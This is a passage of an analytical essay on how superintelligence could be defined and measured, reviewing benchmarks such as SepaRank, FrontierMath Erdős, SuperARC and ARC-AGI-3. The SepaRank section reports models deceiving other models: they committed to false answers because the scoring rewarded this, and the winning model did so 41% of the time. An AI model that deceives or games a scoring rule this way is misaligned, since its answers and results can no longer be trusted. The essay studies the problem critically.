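Chojecki uses a geometric mean for the overall index, but defines superintelligence partly by the share of task families the machine covers. The machine covers a family if it outperforms the experts by at least 2 standard errors, and it must cover at least 95% of the families.

Chojecki also requires a margin of at least 2 in every family. That would make coverage exactly 1, so the 0.95 requirement has no effect. Chojecki notices this but keeps the lower figure "as a reminder".

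Requiring success in 100% of families rather than 95% would matter in practice. Suppose there are 20 families, a machine's true lead is 3 standard errors in each, and passing a family requires a measured lead of at least 2. Because of chance variation, the machine passes any one family about 84% of the time. If the results are independent, it passes all 20 only 3% of the time, and at least 19 of them 15% of the time. A rule that requires success in every family therefore needs large tests, or it will reject most machines that should pass. With four times as many tasks in each family, the same lead would equal 6 standard errors, and the machine would almost always pass all 20.

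A 95% threshold for "virtually all" allows no exceptions in a list of ten families, because nine would be only 90%. The list would need at least 20 families to allow one exception.

Besides coverage, Chojecki requires the machine to keep improving itself, coordinate well with other agents and do its work cheaply. A machine that beat every team of experts but couldn't improve itself would not qualify, so this definition is narrower than Bostrom's.

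### Is every weighting arbitrary?

These difficulties fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that any single score for intelligence is arbitrary. Their objection also applies to formulas that penalise severe weaknesses, such as Fourati's.

GPT-5's scores partly support this. With no limits on the weights, its weighted mean can be anything from 0%, with all the weight on memory storage, to 100%, with all the weight on mathematics. Those weights are unreasonable, but even if every domain must have between 5% and 15% of the total, the mean ranges from 43.5% to 70.5%, so the figure of 57% is much less precise than it looks.

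But the ranking of two systems can be much more certain than their scores. With weights between 5% and 15%, GPT-4's total ranges from 15.5% to 38.5%, and even its highest total is below GPT-5's lowest. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so it can't fall behind under any set of weights. The minimum and the geometric mean can't put GPT-4 ahead either, though they give both models 0.

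Weights affect how two systems rank when each is better than the other in some domain. A system that scored 5 in all ten domains would total 50% under any weights, which is within GPT-5's range. Whether it ranks above GPT-5 depends on how much we value mathematics compared with memory. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about cases like this.

The weights given to different domains wouldn't matter for a machine that was far ahead of people in all of them, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt we will see one. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with surprising weaknesses, and they think people will continue to outperform machines at some things as long as the two work differently. If they are right, the weights will usually matter. To judge whether a machine that is brilliant at science but poor at handling objects is superintelligent, a tester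 would have to decide how much handling objects matters.

A common reply is to stop combining the domains and report the whole profile, as Burnell and colleagues do. This removes the weights between domains but not the weights inside them. GPT-5's 6 out of 10 for auditory processing came mostly from speech recognition, which Hendrycks and colleagues made worth 40% of the domain. If the domain's five abilities had equal weights, GPT-5 would score about 3.3 out of 10. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that there are many ways to score each faculty, and suggest that statistical models of a system's capabilities could give more reliable results than simple totals.

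A profile also doesn't settle whether a system is superintelligent. If a law or company policy takes effect when a system becomes superintelligent, somebody has to decide which profiles qualify. Choosing that rule before seeing the results would prevent anyone from picking weights to suit a particular system. Testers could also report how the verdict changes under other reasonable rules, so that readers can see whether it depends on a judgement about which abilities matter.

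## How can abilities beyond any human's be measured?

An examiner needs questions hard enough that even the best candidates miss some, and needs to know which answers are right. Both are difficult when the candidate is better than the examiner. Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* that above the human level, examiners "may not know which tasks are both hard and verifiable".

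Mathematics shows how quickly tests run out. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, recall that language models took about three years to pass 90% on a set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. When the 2025 problems of the American competition AIME came out, the model Grok-3 scored 93% straight away. Marro and colleagues expect a "post-comprehension regime", in which people can no longer do one or more of these things:

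- write questions that separate the best models
- confirm that a reference answer is right
- judge a long answer as a whole
- tell a hard question from a badly posed one

According to Genewein and colleagues, designing general tests that can measure abilities beyond the human level and need little or no human input is an open research problem.

### Checking is often easier than finding

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. To find them by hand, you might divide by 2, 3, 5 and so on until you reach 89, the 24th prime. But if somebody tells you the answer is 89 × 97, you can check it with one multiplication, so an examiner can mark the answer even if they could never have found the factors.

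Domains differ in how far this helps:

| How we learn whether an answer is right | Examples |
|---|---|
| A program or a fixed rule settles it | winning at chess, factorising numbers, formal proofs |
| People can confirm a specific error, but not the whole answer | long proofs in ordinary language, large programs |
| We wait | forecasts |
| Nobody agrees on a check | literary quality, wise advice |

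One domain can contain several of these cases. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who won, but no human can reliably say whether a strong program's 23rd move was the best available.

### Contests

Where two players can compete directly, the result does the marking. The Elo system, which chess players use, turns many results into ratings. The chance that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

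Here E_A and E_B are the two ratings, and a draw counts as half a win. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%.

Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every rating changes nothing. *The Token Games* (2026), in which language models set each other puzzles, therefore gives an arbitrarily chosen model a rating of 1,000 and rates the others relative to it. The ratings have no upper limit, which makes them attractive for testing machines that surpass humans.

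However, a single rating can hide serious weaknesses. Researchers have beaten very strong Go programs with simple strategies designed to exploit them. Contests also need a winner that everyone accepts, which most intellectual work doesn't have.

### Problems nobody has solved

Another approach is to ask for answers that no human has found. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems, each with a program that checks proposed answers. Such programs work best when the answer is a concrete object, such as a graph with certain properties. If no such object exists, no answer can pass the check. For a similar benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, the designers estimate that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable.

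*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and requires formal proofs. Each conjecture is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model solves a problem by proving or disproving the conjecture. With $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other models solved none.

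A fixed list also counts a system's failures, which addresses the mathematician Terence Tao's objection that companies announce only their successes. But requiring proofs in Lean may underestimate a system that finds a correct argument but fails to write it in that language.

The score depends heavily on which problems are chosen. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested AI models on unproved conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the 492 conjectures at up to $50 each, and Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random 100 at up to $200 each. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. For almost half, the sequence's entry in the standard encyclopedia listed no references or links. A machine that resolves one has done something new, but a good mathematician might not have found it difficult.

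Famous problems are better evidence, because many strong mathematicians have tried them and failed. AI systems have solved some, including Erdős's unit distance conjecture. But even a list of famous problems compares AI systems with people unfairly. Bloom chose the 68 problems from those that people had not solved, so every mathematician in history has scored zero on them. A system that solves two is ahead of everyone on that list, but it may be unable to solve many problems that people solved long ago. A fair test would also need new problems that neither people nor AI systems have seen.

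Many research questions aren't suited to Lean. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes theoretical physics among its 82 unresolved problems and uses four AI models to grade the answers without reference solutions. This widens the range of subjects but brings back the original difficulty, since the graders may share the candidate's mistakes. People can grade such work, but it takes a lot of expert time. In the second round of a project called First Proof, thirty experts refereed just 39 submissions.

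### Finding errors without an answer key

Even if we don't know the right answer, we may know that two answers can't both be right. Suppose a forecasting system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team has to get through the group stage to win, so at least one forecast is wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who should win. The researchers transformed 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's ratings before and after. The two ratings differed by more than 0.05 in about 20% of cases and by more than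 0.5 in 0.09%, or roughly 180 positions.

In another test, the researchers played the move Leela recommended and then had Leela rate the new position. In one position from a master-level game, playing the recommended move cut Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to zero. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the number of failures by a factor of only three to seven.

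Each failed consistency check proves that the machine made a mistake, but passing them all is very weak evidence of ability. A program that rated every chess position as 0 would pass every check and be useless. Failing some checks doesn't rule out superhuman ability either, because Leela fails some and still beats every human player. Consistency checks are a good way to find out how far to trust a machine's individual decisions, but they can't show that it is better than people.

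### Letting the models write the questions

AI models might be able to write hard enough questions if people can't. In *MathDuels* (2026), 19 models each wrote 30 mathematics problems. Of these 570 problems, 559 were valid, and each model tried to solve those written by the others.

A model could win such duels with trick questions. It could ask "What number am I thinking of?" or multiply two huge primes and ask its opponent for the factors. The factors are easy to check, but the model that set the question didn't need to be any better at factorising than its opponent.

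Han and colleagues designed SepaRank to make these tricks unprofitable. One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Five other models, the solvers, each report a probability that the committed answer is yes. The proposer earns points for making the solvers disagree:

proposer's reward = 4 × the variance of the reported probabilities

Multiplying by 4 makes the highest possible reward 1. Each solver receives a penalty called the Brier loss:

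solver's loss = (reported probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the proposer committed to yes and 0 if it committed to no. On average, solvers do best by reporting the probability they believe. If the solvers can't know the answer, they should all report 0.5. The variance is then zero, so the proposer gains nothing from asking about a secret number.

One question in the experiments was whether France shares a land border with Brazil. It does, because French Guiana is part of France. Suppose five solvers gave these invented reports:

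| Solver | Reported probability of yes | Loss if the proposer committed to yes | Loss if it committed to no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| **Average** | **0.6** | **0.27** | **0.47** |

The reports differ from their average by 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.5. The squares of these differences average 0.112, so the proposer earns 4 × 0.112, or about 0.45.

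Every model takes a turn as proposer in each round. The organisers then calculate how many standard deviations each model's reward as a proposer and losses as a solver are from the field's average. The model's score for the round is the mean of these two results. For example, a model whose reward is 2 standard deviations above average and whose losses are 1 standard deviation better than average scores 1.5. These scores add up over the game. Between rounds, the organisers choose strong solvers increasingly often, so that proposers can't do well just by asking questions that catch out the weakest models.

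### What SepaRank measured

Han and colleagues ran ten games of 20 rounds with 11 models. In one version, the proposers asked questions in plain language, and in the other they wrote short programs and asked what the programs would return. GPT-5.5 came first in both and GPT-4o-mini came last. The scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average results on ordinary benchmarks.

That correlation is encouraging, but the models tested ranged from an old, small one to some of the strongest available at the time, and almost any sensible test would rank them in roughly the right order. The correlation also shows agreement only where human-written benchmarks still work, and there is nothing to compare the scores with beyond that point.

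The scoring also rewards lying. In the table, the proposer earns 0.45 whether it commits to the true answer or the false one, because the committed answer doesn't appear in the formula for its reward. Lying moves the heavy losses onto A, B and C, the rivals who knew the geography. Over several rounds, lying can also increase the proposer's reward, because some solvers start to expect lies while others keep answering truthfully. In the version with programs, false commitments earned proposers 2.4 times as much as honest ones. According to arxiviq's summary of the research, *measuring intelligence beyond human*, the winner, GPT-5.5, committed to a false answer 41% of the time.

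Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-lowest losses as a solver but finished fifth, because most of its programs contained comments that explained what they did, so the other models agreed on the answers. Models could also copy questions that had worked before, and repeats rose from 3% of the plain-language questions at the start to 20% at the end.

Han and colleagues suggest that splitting a group requires an understanding of how the others think, so one could count successful deception as a social skill. But deception makes the score a poor measure of reasoning. For programs, a simple remedy is to run the program and use its real output as the outcome. Open-ended questions may have no such output, yet they are where a test without a judge would be most useful.

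### Can a ranking show that a machine is superhuman?

A ranking of machines alone can't show that any of them is superhuman. SepaRank scores each player by its distance from the group's average, so one player would win even if all of them were weak, and the scores could stay the same if every player became ten times as capable.

Having people compete against the programs solves part of this problem. Because chess programs and grandmasters have played each other, we can tell from their ratings that the programs are superhuman. We can also use the rating gap to estimate how often a program would win.

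The further a machine's ability is above any human's, the more its rating depends on assumptions. If machine A is rated 400 points above the best human and machine B is rated 400 above A, the Elo formula predicts that B would score 99% against that human, even if the two have never played each other. Such a prediction can fail against an opponent with an unusual strategy, as the weaknesses of Go programs show.

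A ranking can establish superhuman ability in a domain if strong people take part and the contest consists of the work we care about. The second condition matters because if the best human solvers joined SepaRank and lost, the machines might only be better at guessing when other machines lie.

### People as referees

Marro and colleagues give people a smaller job, which they may be able to keep doing for longer as AI improves. A mathematician may be unable to certify that a 50-page proof is correct, but can often decide whether one step on page 31 is wrong once somebody points to it.

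In one method, a model writes a question and its own answer, which other models can attack. If the answer is wrong or the question is badly posed, the question is thrown out. Otherwise a second model answers it, and the first model either accepts that answer or names a specific error. A panel of other models votes on whether the error is real. If the panel is not unanimous, people judge the dispute, looking only at the alleged error. An answer counts as correct if no one proves it wrong.

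A test of this approach used eight models and 44 areas of mathematics, and produced 352 questions and 2,464 answers. The human referees, who all had postgraduate degrees in mathematics or computer science, needed about 90 hours. The resulting scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with results from three mathematics competitions.

The researchers tested whether weak referees can judge strong candidates by replacing the human referees with each model in turn. GPT-3.5, the weakest at solving the problems, agreed with the human verdicts 93% of the time, and the final rankings hardly changed. The result is promising, but the reported agreement rates seem to come from only 61 verdicts, since they are all multiples of 1/61.

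The main weakness is that a wrong answer can pass because every critic missed the error. If all the models share a blind spot, the panel will be unanimous and no person will see the mistake. Marro and colleagues accept that correctness in their sense depends on who the critics are, and that a stronger critic might overturn today's results. Their scores are also relative, like Elo ratings. The method works only where someone can demonstrate an error by pointing to a small part of the answer, so they leave open whether it could work for ethics, creative writing or policy.

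### Tests based on compression

Some researchers want a scale that doesn't depend on people. They start from the idea that to understand a pattern is to describe it briefly. The thousand-digit string 010101… has a very short description, "repeat 01 five hundred times", and whoever finds that description can also predict the next digit. For a random string, no description is much shorter than the string.

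Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, published in 2026, present a test for superintelligence based on this idea. They gave language models 100 short strings of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that reproduces each. The score is:

score = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁ is the share of correct answers that capture a pattern, ρ₂ the share that only list the positions of the ones, and ρ₃ the share that simply print the string. Each δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the answers compress the strings. The best language model, GPT-4.5, listed positions every time with a δ₂ of 0.419, so it scored 0.042. The researchers' method for estimating complexity gets a perfect 1.000.

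There are several reasons to doubt that this measures superintelligence:

- **The top score is true by design.** The researchers use their method to define good compression, so its score of 1.000 is not a discovery. It also means that a specialised program with no other abilities can get full marks.
- **The ranking is strange.** GPT-4o-mini printed every string and scored 0.008. Fifteen other models, including GPT-5.2, scored zero because all their answers were wrong. The researchers conclude that newer models have got worse at basic reasoning. But GPT-5.2 can surely copy a short string, so the zeros may reflect how the models understood the request.
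- **Printing is sometimes right.** By the theory's own standard, a random string has no better description, yet printing it earns at most a hundredth of the marks.
- **The strings are narrow.** Models did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers. The researchers put this down to memory and left those sequences out of the main score.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at SuperARC yet lack social intelligence or common sense. They also conclude that AI needs symbolic methods like their own. According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), the senior author, Hector Zenil, founded a company that applies "Superintelligence" to healthcare, so he has a commercial interest in the field.

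In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) adds that SuperARC doesn't rule out rival answers. For example, the series a, b, b, c, c could continue with c if each letter appears once more than the one before, or with d if every letter after a appears twice. His own test, C-test ONE, shows enough of each series that no equally simple rule gives a different continuation.

C-test ONE also treats human knowledge as part of intelligence, so a series might consist of the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols. An AI model writes each question by inventing a rule and applying it to produce a series. This is much easier than working out the rule from the series, so a weak examiner can write questions for a strong candidate.

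Hernández-Orallo measures difficulty by looking for the hint that lets a small language model continue the series correctly with the least information and processing combined. If the hint contains 20 bits and the model then processes 1,024 (2¹⁰) words or parts of words, the difficulty is 20 + 10 = 30 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work needed to find the answer by a systematic search.

Of 151 series, 51 passed every check. Twelve models tried them and solved the series rated harder on this scale less often (a correlation of −0.79). The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, should solve fewer than a third of series above about 190 bits, and the hardest series was at 380 bits. The scale therefore extends well above that model's level, but has few questions in its upper part.

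This comes closer to an absolute scale than any ranking does, but the number of bits depends on which small model the tester uses, and a shorter hint may exist that nobody has found. The test also covers only series, mostly based on Western culture. No people took it, so we don't know where the best human would be on the scale, and a machine's score in bits can't yet show that the machine is superhuman.

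### Which domains can support a superhuman test now?

Testers can already measure superhuman ability in games, where people and machines can play each other. Formal mathematics is nearly as suitable for testing, provided that the problems include new ones as well as old ones that people have failed to solve. The same methods should work for parts of programming and engineering where a measurement can show which result is better, such as how fast a correct program runs. Testers can also compare a machine's forecasts with those of the best human forecasters, but they have to wait for the events.

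Long informal proofs and large pieces of software are harder to evaluate. Critics can expose specific errors, so a tester can show that a system makes fewer known mistakes than a team of experts. Errors that nobody noticed remain uncounted, and they may be the most important ones if the system is far ahead of its critics.

So far, we can test only parts of social judgement this way. A tester could check whether a machine predicts people's behaviour better than experienced negotiators do, or whether it persuades more people than they do, but neither result would show that it makes good decisions. Fluri and colleagues give the example of bail. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed another crime, and people disagree about what decision would be fair. Consistency checks can expose absurd decisions, and they showed that GPT-3.5 was sometimes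 more likely to grant bail to a suspect with more crimes on record. But when a consistent machine disagrees with the wisest people we can find, we have no agreed way to tell whether its judgement is better than theirs or mistaken.

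## Is a list of human domains the wrong test?

The domain lists proposed so far start from what people can do or care about. Some researchers think this is the wrong place to start. They would judge a machine by how well it does in every possible environment, or by how fast it learns, and they don't expect it to resemble a human mind.

They argue in part that a machine can do well on a list for the wrong reason. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that intelligence tests rest on the assumption that the candidate isn't just a collection of programs for answering common test questions. This is safe to assume of a person, but a computer could run one program for shape puzzles, another for number series and another for verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. Adding more tests would help, but somebody has to decide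 which ones.

### Success in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoid this decision by including everything. They say that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions.
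- **μ** is an environment, such as a game of chess. It gives the agent observations and rewards, and the rewards determine the goal.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward in each can't exceed 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
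- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

In one simple environment, the agent repeatedly chooses up or down and gets a reward whenever its choice differs from the previous one. An agent that always alternates gets the largest possible total. One that chooses at random gets about half as much on average, and one that always chooses up gets nothing. If the shortest program for this environment is 10 bits long, the environment's weight is 1/1,024. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million.

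This definition needs no list of domains because the sum includes every task that a computer could simulate, even tasks nobody has thought of. It also gives specialised machines low scores. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score lower than a simple program that remembers which actions led to rewards, because Deep Blue can't exploit even the simplest patterns outside chess.

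However, nobody can compute the score. If we find a 500-bit program for an environment, we know K is at most 500. To rule out a shorter program, we would need to know what all the shorter ones do, and some of them run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms, so a real test could only use a sample. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random and replacing K with a measure that also counts running time. Hernández-Orallo's C-test is a related method that can be used in practice, but its test takers only predict patterns and don't act on an environment.

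Legg and Hutter don't see this as a fault in the definition. They point out that mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though nobody can check for every possible regularity. That seems a fair reply, but the weights raise a more serious problem.

The weighting is still arbitrary, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a change of 20 bits can multiply a weight by about a million. In a language with a very short instruction for "a game of chess", chess would be one of the simplest environments and Deep Blue's score would rise sharply. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but accept that it can change how agents compare and that nobody has found an elegant solution.

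Even in an ordinary language, the tasks people care about get very little weight. If the shortest description of chess has 1,000 bits, its weight is about 1 in 10³⁰¹, so a machine that went from hopeless to perfect at chess alone would add almost nothing to its score. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning programs. A machine could therefore be well ahead of us on this scale and still be poor at science or negotiation.

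They justify the weights by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. I think the example shows that a good learner should try simple explanations first, but doesn't show that success in simple environments matters more than success in complex ones.

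### Why skill can be bought

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its existing knowledge and experience. Suppose two students get 90% on an exam, one after reading the textbook once and the other after memorising the answers to 10,000 past questions. Their skill looks the same, but we would expect the first to cope much better if the syllabus changed. AI developers can similarly increase a system's skill by paying for more training data.

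Legg and Hutter agree that fast learning matters, since a slow learner misses out on rewards, but they don't count the computing power a system uses. They argue that if a rat could think as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure learning. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the candidate must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic concepts, such as objects and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. In a 2020 competition, the winning program solved about 20% of the puzzles.

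*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how developers can get round this. A model invents new puzzles, solves them and checks the solutions, and the developers then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, a new one will probably resemble something the model has practised. The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote that 3 meant green, as it does in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but not that it had memorised the answers.

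### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to do it. The score for each level is:

level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

A machine that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating people, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a machine that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

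At launch, the best model scored 0.50%. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the best verified score had reached 7.78% by July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its reasoning between requests. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores as of December:

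| Model | Notes only | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC-AGI-2 has gone the same way. The winning score in its annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean a machine learns better than every human. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two finished it. The human standard for each level is roughly the median among those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra did use fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it was clearly better than a typical player.

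*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents this as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. But the score counts only moves in the game, not the computation used to choose them. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or some $340 for each of the 55 games. The score also excludes how much text the model was trained on, although prior experience is part of Chollet's definition. It is therefore a good measure of how few moves a system needs in an unfamiliar game, but a less complete measure of learning efficiency.

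*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Solving a puzzle may not even show that a model has fully grasped its rule. In *PotARCin* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the right grid for 89% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It passed all five further tests of a puzzle's rule, such as classifying examples and generating new ones, only 58% of the time. A person who solves a puzzle might also fail some of these tests, but the gap is a reason not to rely on one kind of question.

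The Foundation describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target and replaces its tests as machines catch up. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which will test invention, in early 2027. Replacing tests is a sensible way to find out what machines still can't do, but it can't define superintelligence, because a definition shouldn't change whenever a machine meets it.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

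In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues also propose measuring learning, but they object to treating human intelligence as general. They argue that we seem general only because we don't notice what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is bad at chess by the standards of computers. Evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, such as moving around and making sense of what we see.

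They propose a different goal for AI, *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). An SAI can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. It doesn't need all these skills in advance. A machine that could master surgery in an hour but hasn't yet would fail a test of surgery. But it might matter far more than a machine that is already slightly better than surgeons and can't improve. A domain test could account for this by testing each system before and after a fixed period of learning.

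SAI still needs a list, though. Goldfeder and colleagues measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks, so a tester has to choose the tasks. They also leave open what makes a task useful. And which system learns faster can depend on the accuracy required. Suppose one system reaches 80% accuracy in an hour but never gets past 85%, while another takes ten hours to reach 80% and eventually gets to 99%. The first is faster if 80% is enough, but it never reaches 90%.

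### What the No Free Lunch theorem assumes

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that truly general intelligence isn't feasible, citing the No Free Lunch theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, according to the theorem, no search method is better than any other on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. A similar result holds for learning.

For example, a program might see the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and have to guess the third. Program A repeats the second digit, and program B guesses the opposite. Each is right for four of the eight possible strings. No other rule does better, because every pair of opening digits is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another.

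If 000 and 111 each turn up a quarter of the time and the other six strings share the remaining half equally, program A is right two-thirds of the time and program B one-third. The programs tied before only because every string was equally likely.

Real-world problems have patterns that a system can learn to use, so they are not an equal mix of all possible problems. Legg and Hutter replied similarly when critics used the theorem against universal intelligence, noting that their formula doesn't weight all environments equally. The theorem is even less of a problem for Bostrom's definition, which compares a machine with people only in domains of interest. If the theorem did rule out general intelligence, it would rule out SAI too, since no system would learn faster than any other when averaged over all possible tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this by considering only useful tasks, but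 defenders of general intelligence can do the same.

Their argument from limited resources is better. A system that divides its training among many tasks has less for each, so a specialist should outperform it. They conclude that we should use one AI to fold proteins and a different one to fold laundry. How much this matters depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose ten tasks each require 10 units of training, 8 of which are the same for every task. A single system needs 8 + 10 × 2 = 28 units, while ten separate systems need 100. But training on one task can also make a system worse at another, as Goldfeder and colleagues point out.

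Superintelligence is still possible even if specialised programs always beat general ones at their own tasks, because a superintelligence only has to beat people, not every specialised program. A general system could be worse than a specialised program at predicting protein shapes and still be far better than any biologist. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a general system could match specialised programs by containing specialised parts.

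### Are people general?

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk objected to the claim that human intelligence isn't general. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Musk argued that the claim confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act intelligently in every computable environment, whereas a general intelligence only has to be able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis and Musk think the human brain can do this.

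Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

I don't think either standard helps a tester much. With unlimited time and memory, an old home computer can also compute anything computable, so that condition is too easy to meet. But every finite system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, so nothing could be general by Goldfeder and colleagues' standard. What matters for superintelligence is what a system can learn with the time and data it will actually have. People do quite well by that measure, since we have learned quantum mechanics and computer programming, which our ancestors didn't need.

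### When a brilliant system fails an easy task

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that intelligence means achieving many goals in many environments, but they reject adding up the results. They call an intelligence *familiar* if it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it, and *strange* otherwise. They expect AI to remain strange because its design, training and goals are so different from ours.

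A strange intelligence will make mistakes that look absurd to us. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways no person would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these failures to optical illusions, which would look just as ridiculous to a mind that wasn't subject to them. Some critics conclude from the failures that such programs don't understand what they are looking at, but nobody takes optical illusions as proof that people lack general intelligence.

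The way testers look for mistakes also matters. A program that mislabels one image in 10,000 would score 99.99% on an ordinary test, but someone who searched through a million images could expect to find about 100 failures. Those failures would show what kinds of mistakes the program makes, but not how often it makes them.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got low scores on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Enabling two settings, which let the model retain its reasoning and condense long histories, tripled its scores. It would have been wrong to infer from the original scores that the model couldn't reason.

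So failing a task doesn't refute a claim of superintelligence. Failing a whole domain doesn't necessarily refute it either under Bostrom's 2014 definition, because "virtually all" allows exceptions. Yudkowsky's definition covers every cognitive domain, so it allows none. But strangeness can't excuse every failure, or the claim would be impossible to refute. It is reasonable to ask how much other work depends on the missing ability. A machine with no sense of smell could still run most research projects, while one that forgot yesterday's results would struggle with any of them.

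### Does one system have to do everything?

In a 2019 report, the researcher Eric Drexler argued that superintelligence need not be a single mind. He described a collection of AI services, each doing a particular job, such as translating text or designing circuits. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep extending its abilities. Together, the services might do everything we expect of a superintelligence, even though no single system could do it all.

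The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that training systems for particular tasks would go far enough. He expected it to work well where data is plentiful, as in driving and perhaps much of medicine, law and mathematics. But a chief executive has to choose a strategy, hire people and write speeches, all of which depend on the company, its competitors and the state of the world. There are too few chief executives to supply the training data, and a realistic simulation of their work seems too hard to build. People do such jobs with skills they developed for other purposes. Ngo expected machines to do the same, and saw an early sign of this in GPT-2, a language model that learned to predict text and then did well on other language tasks without further training.

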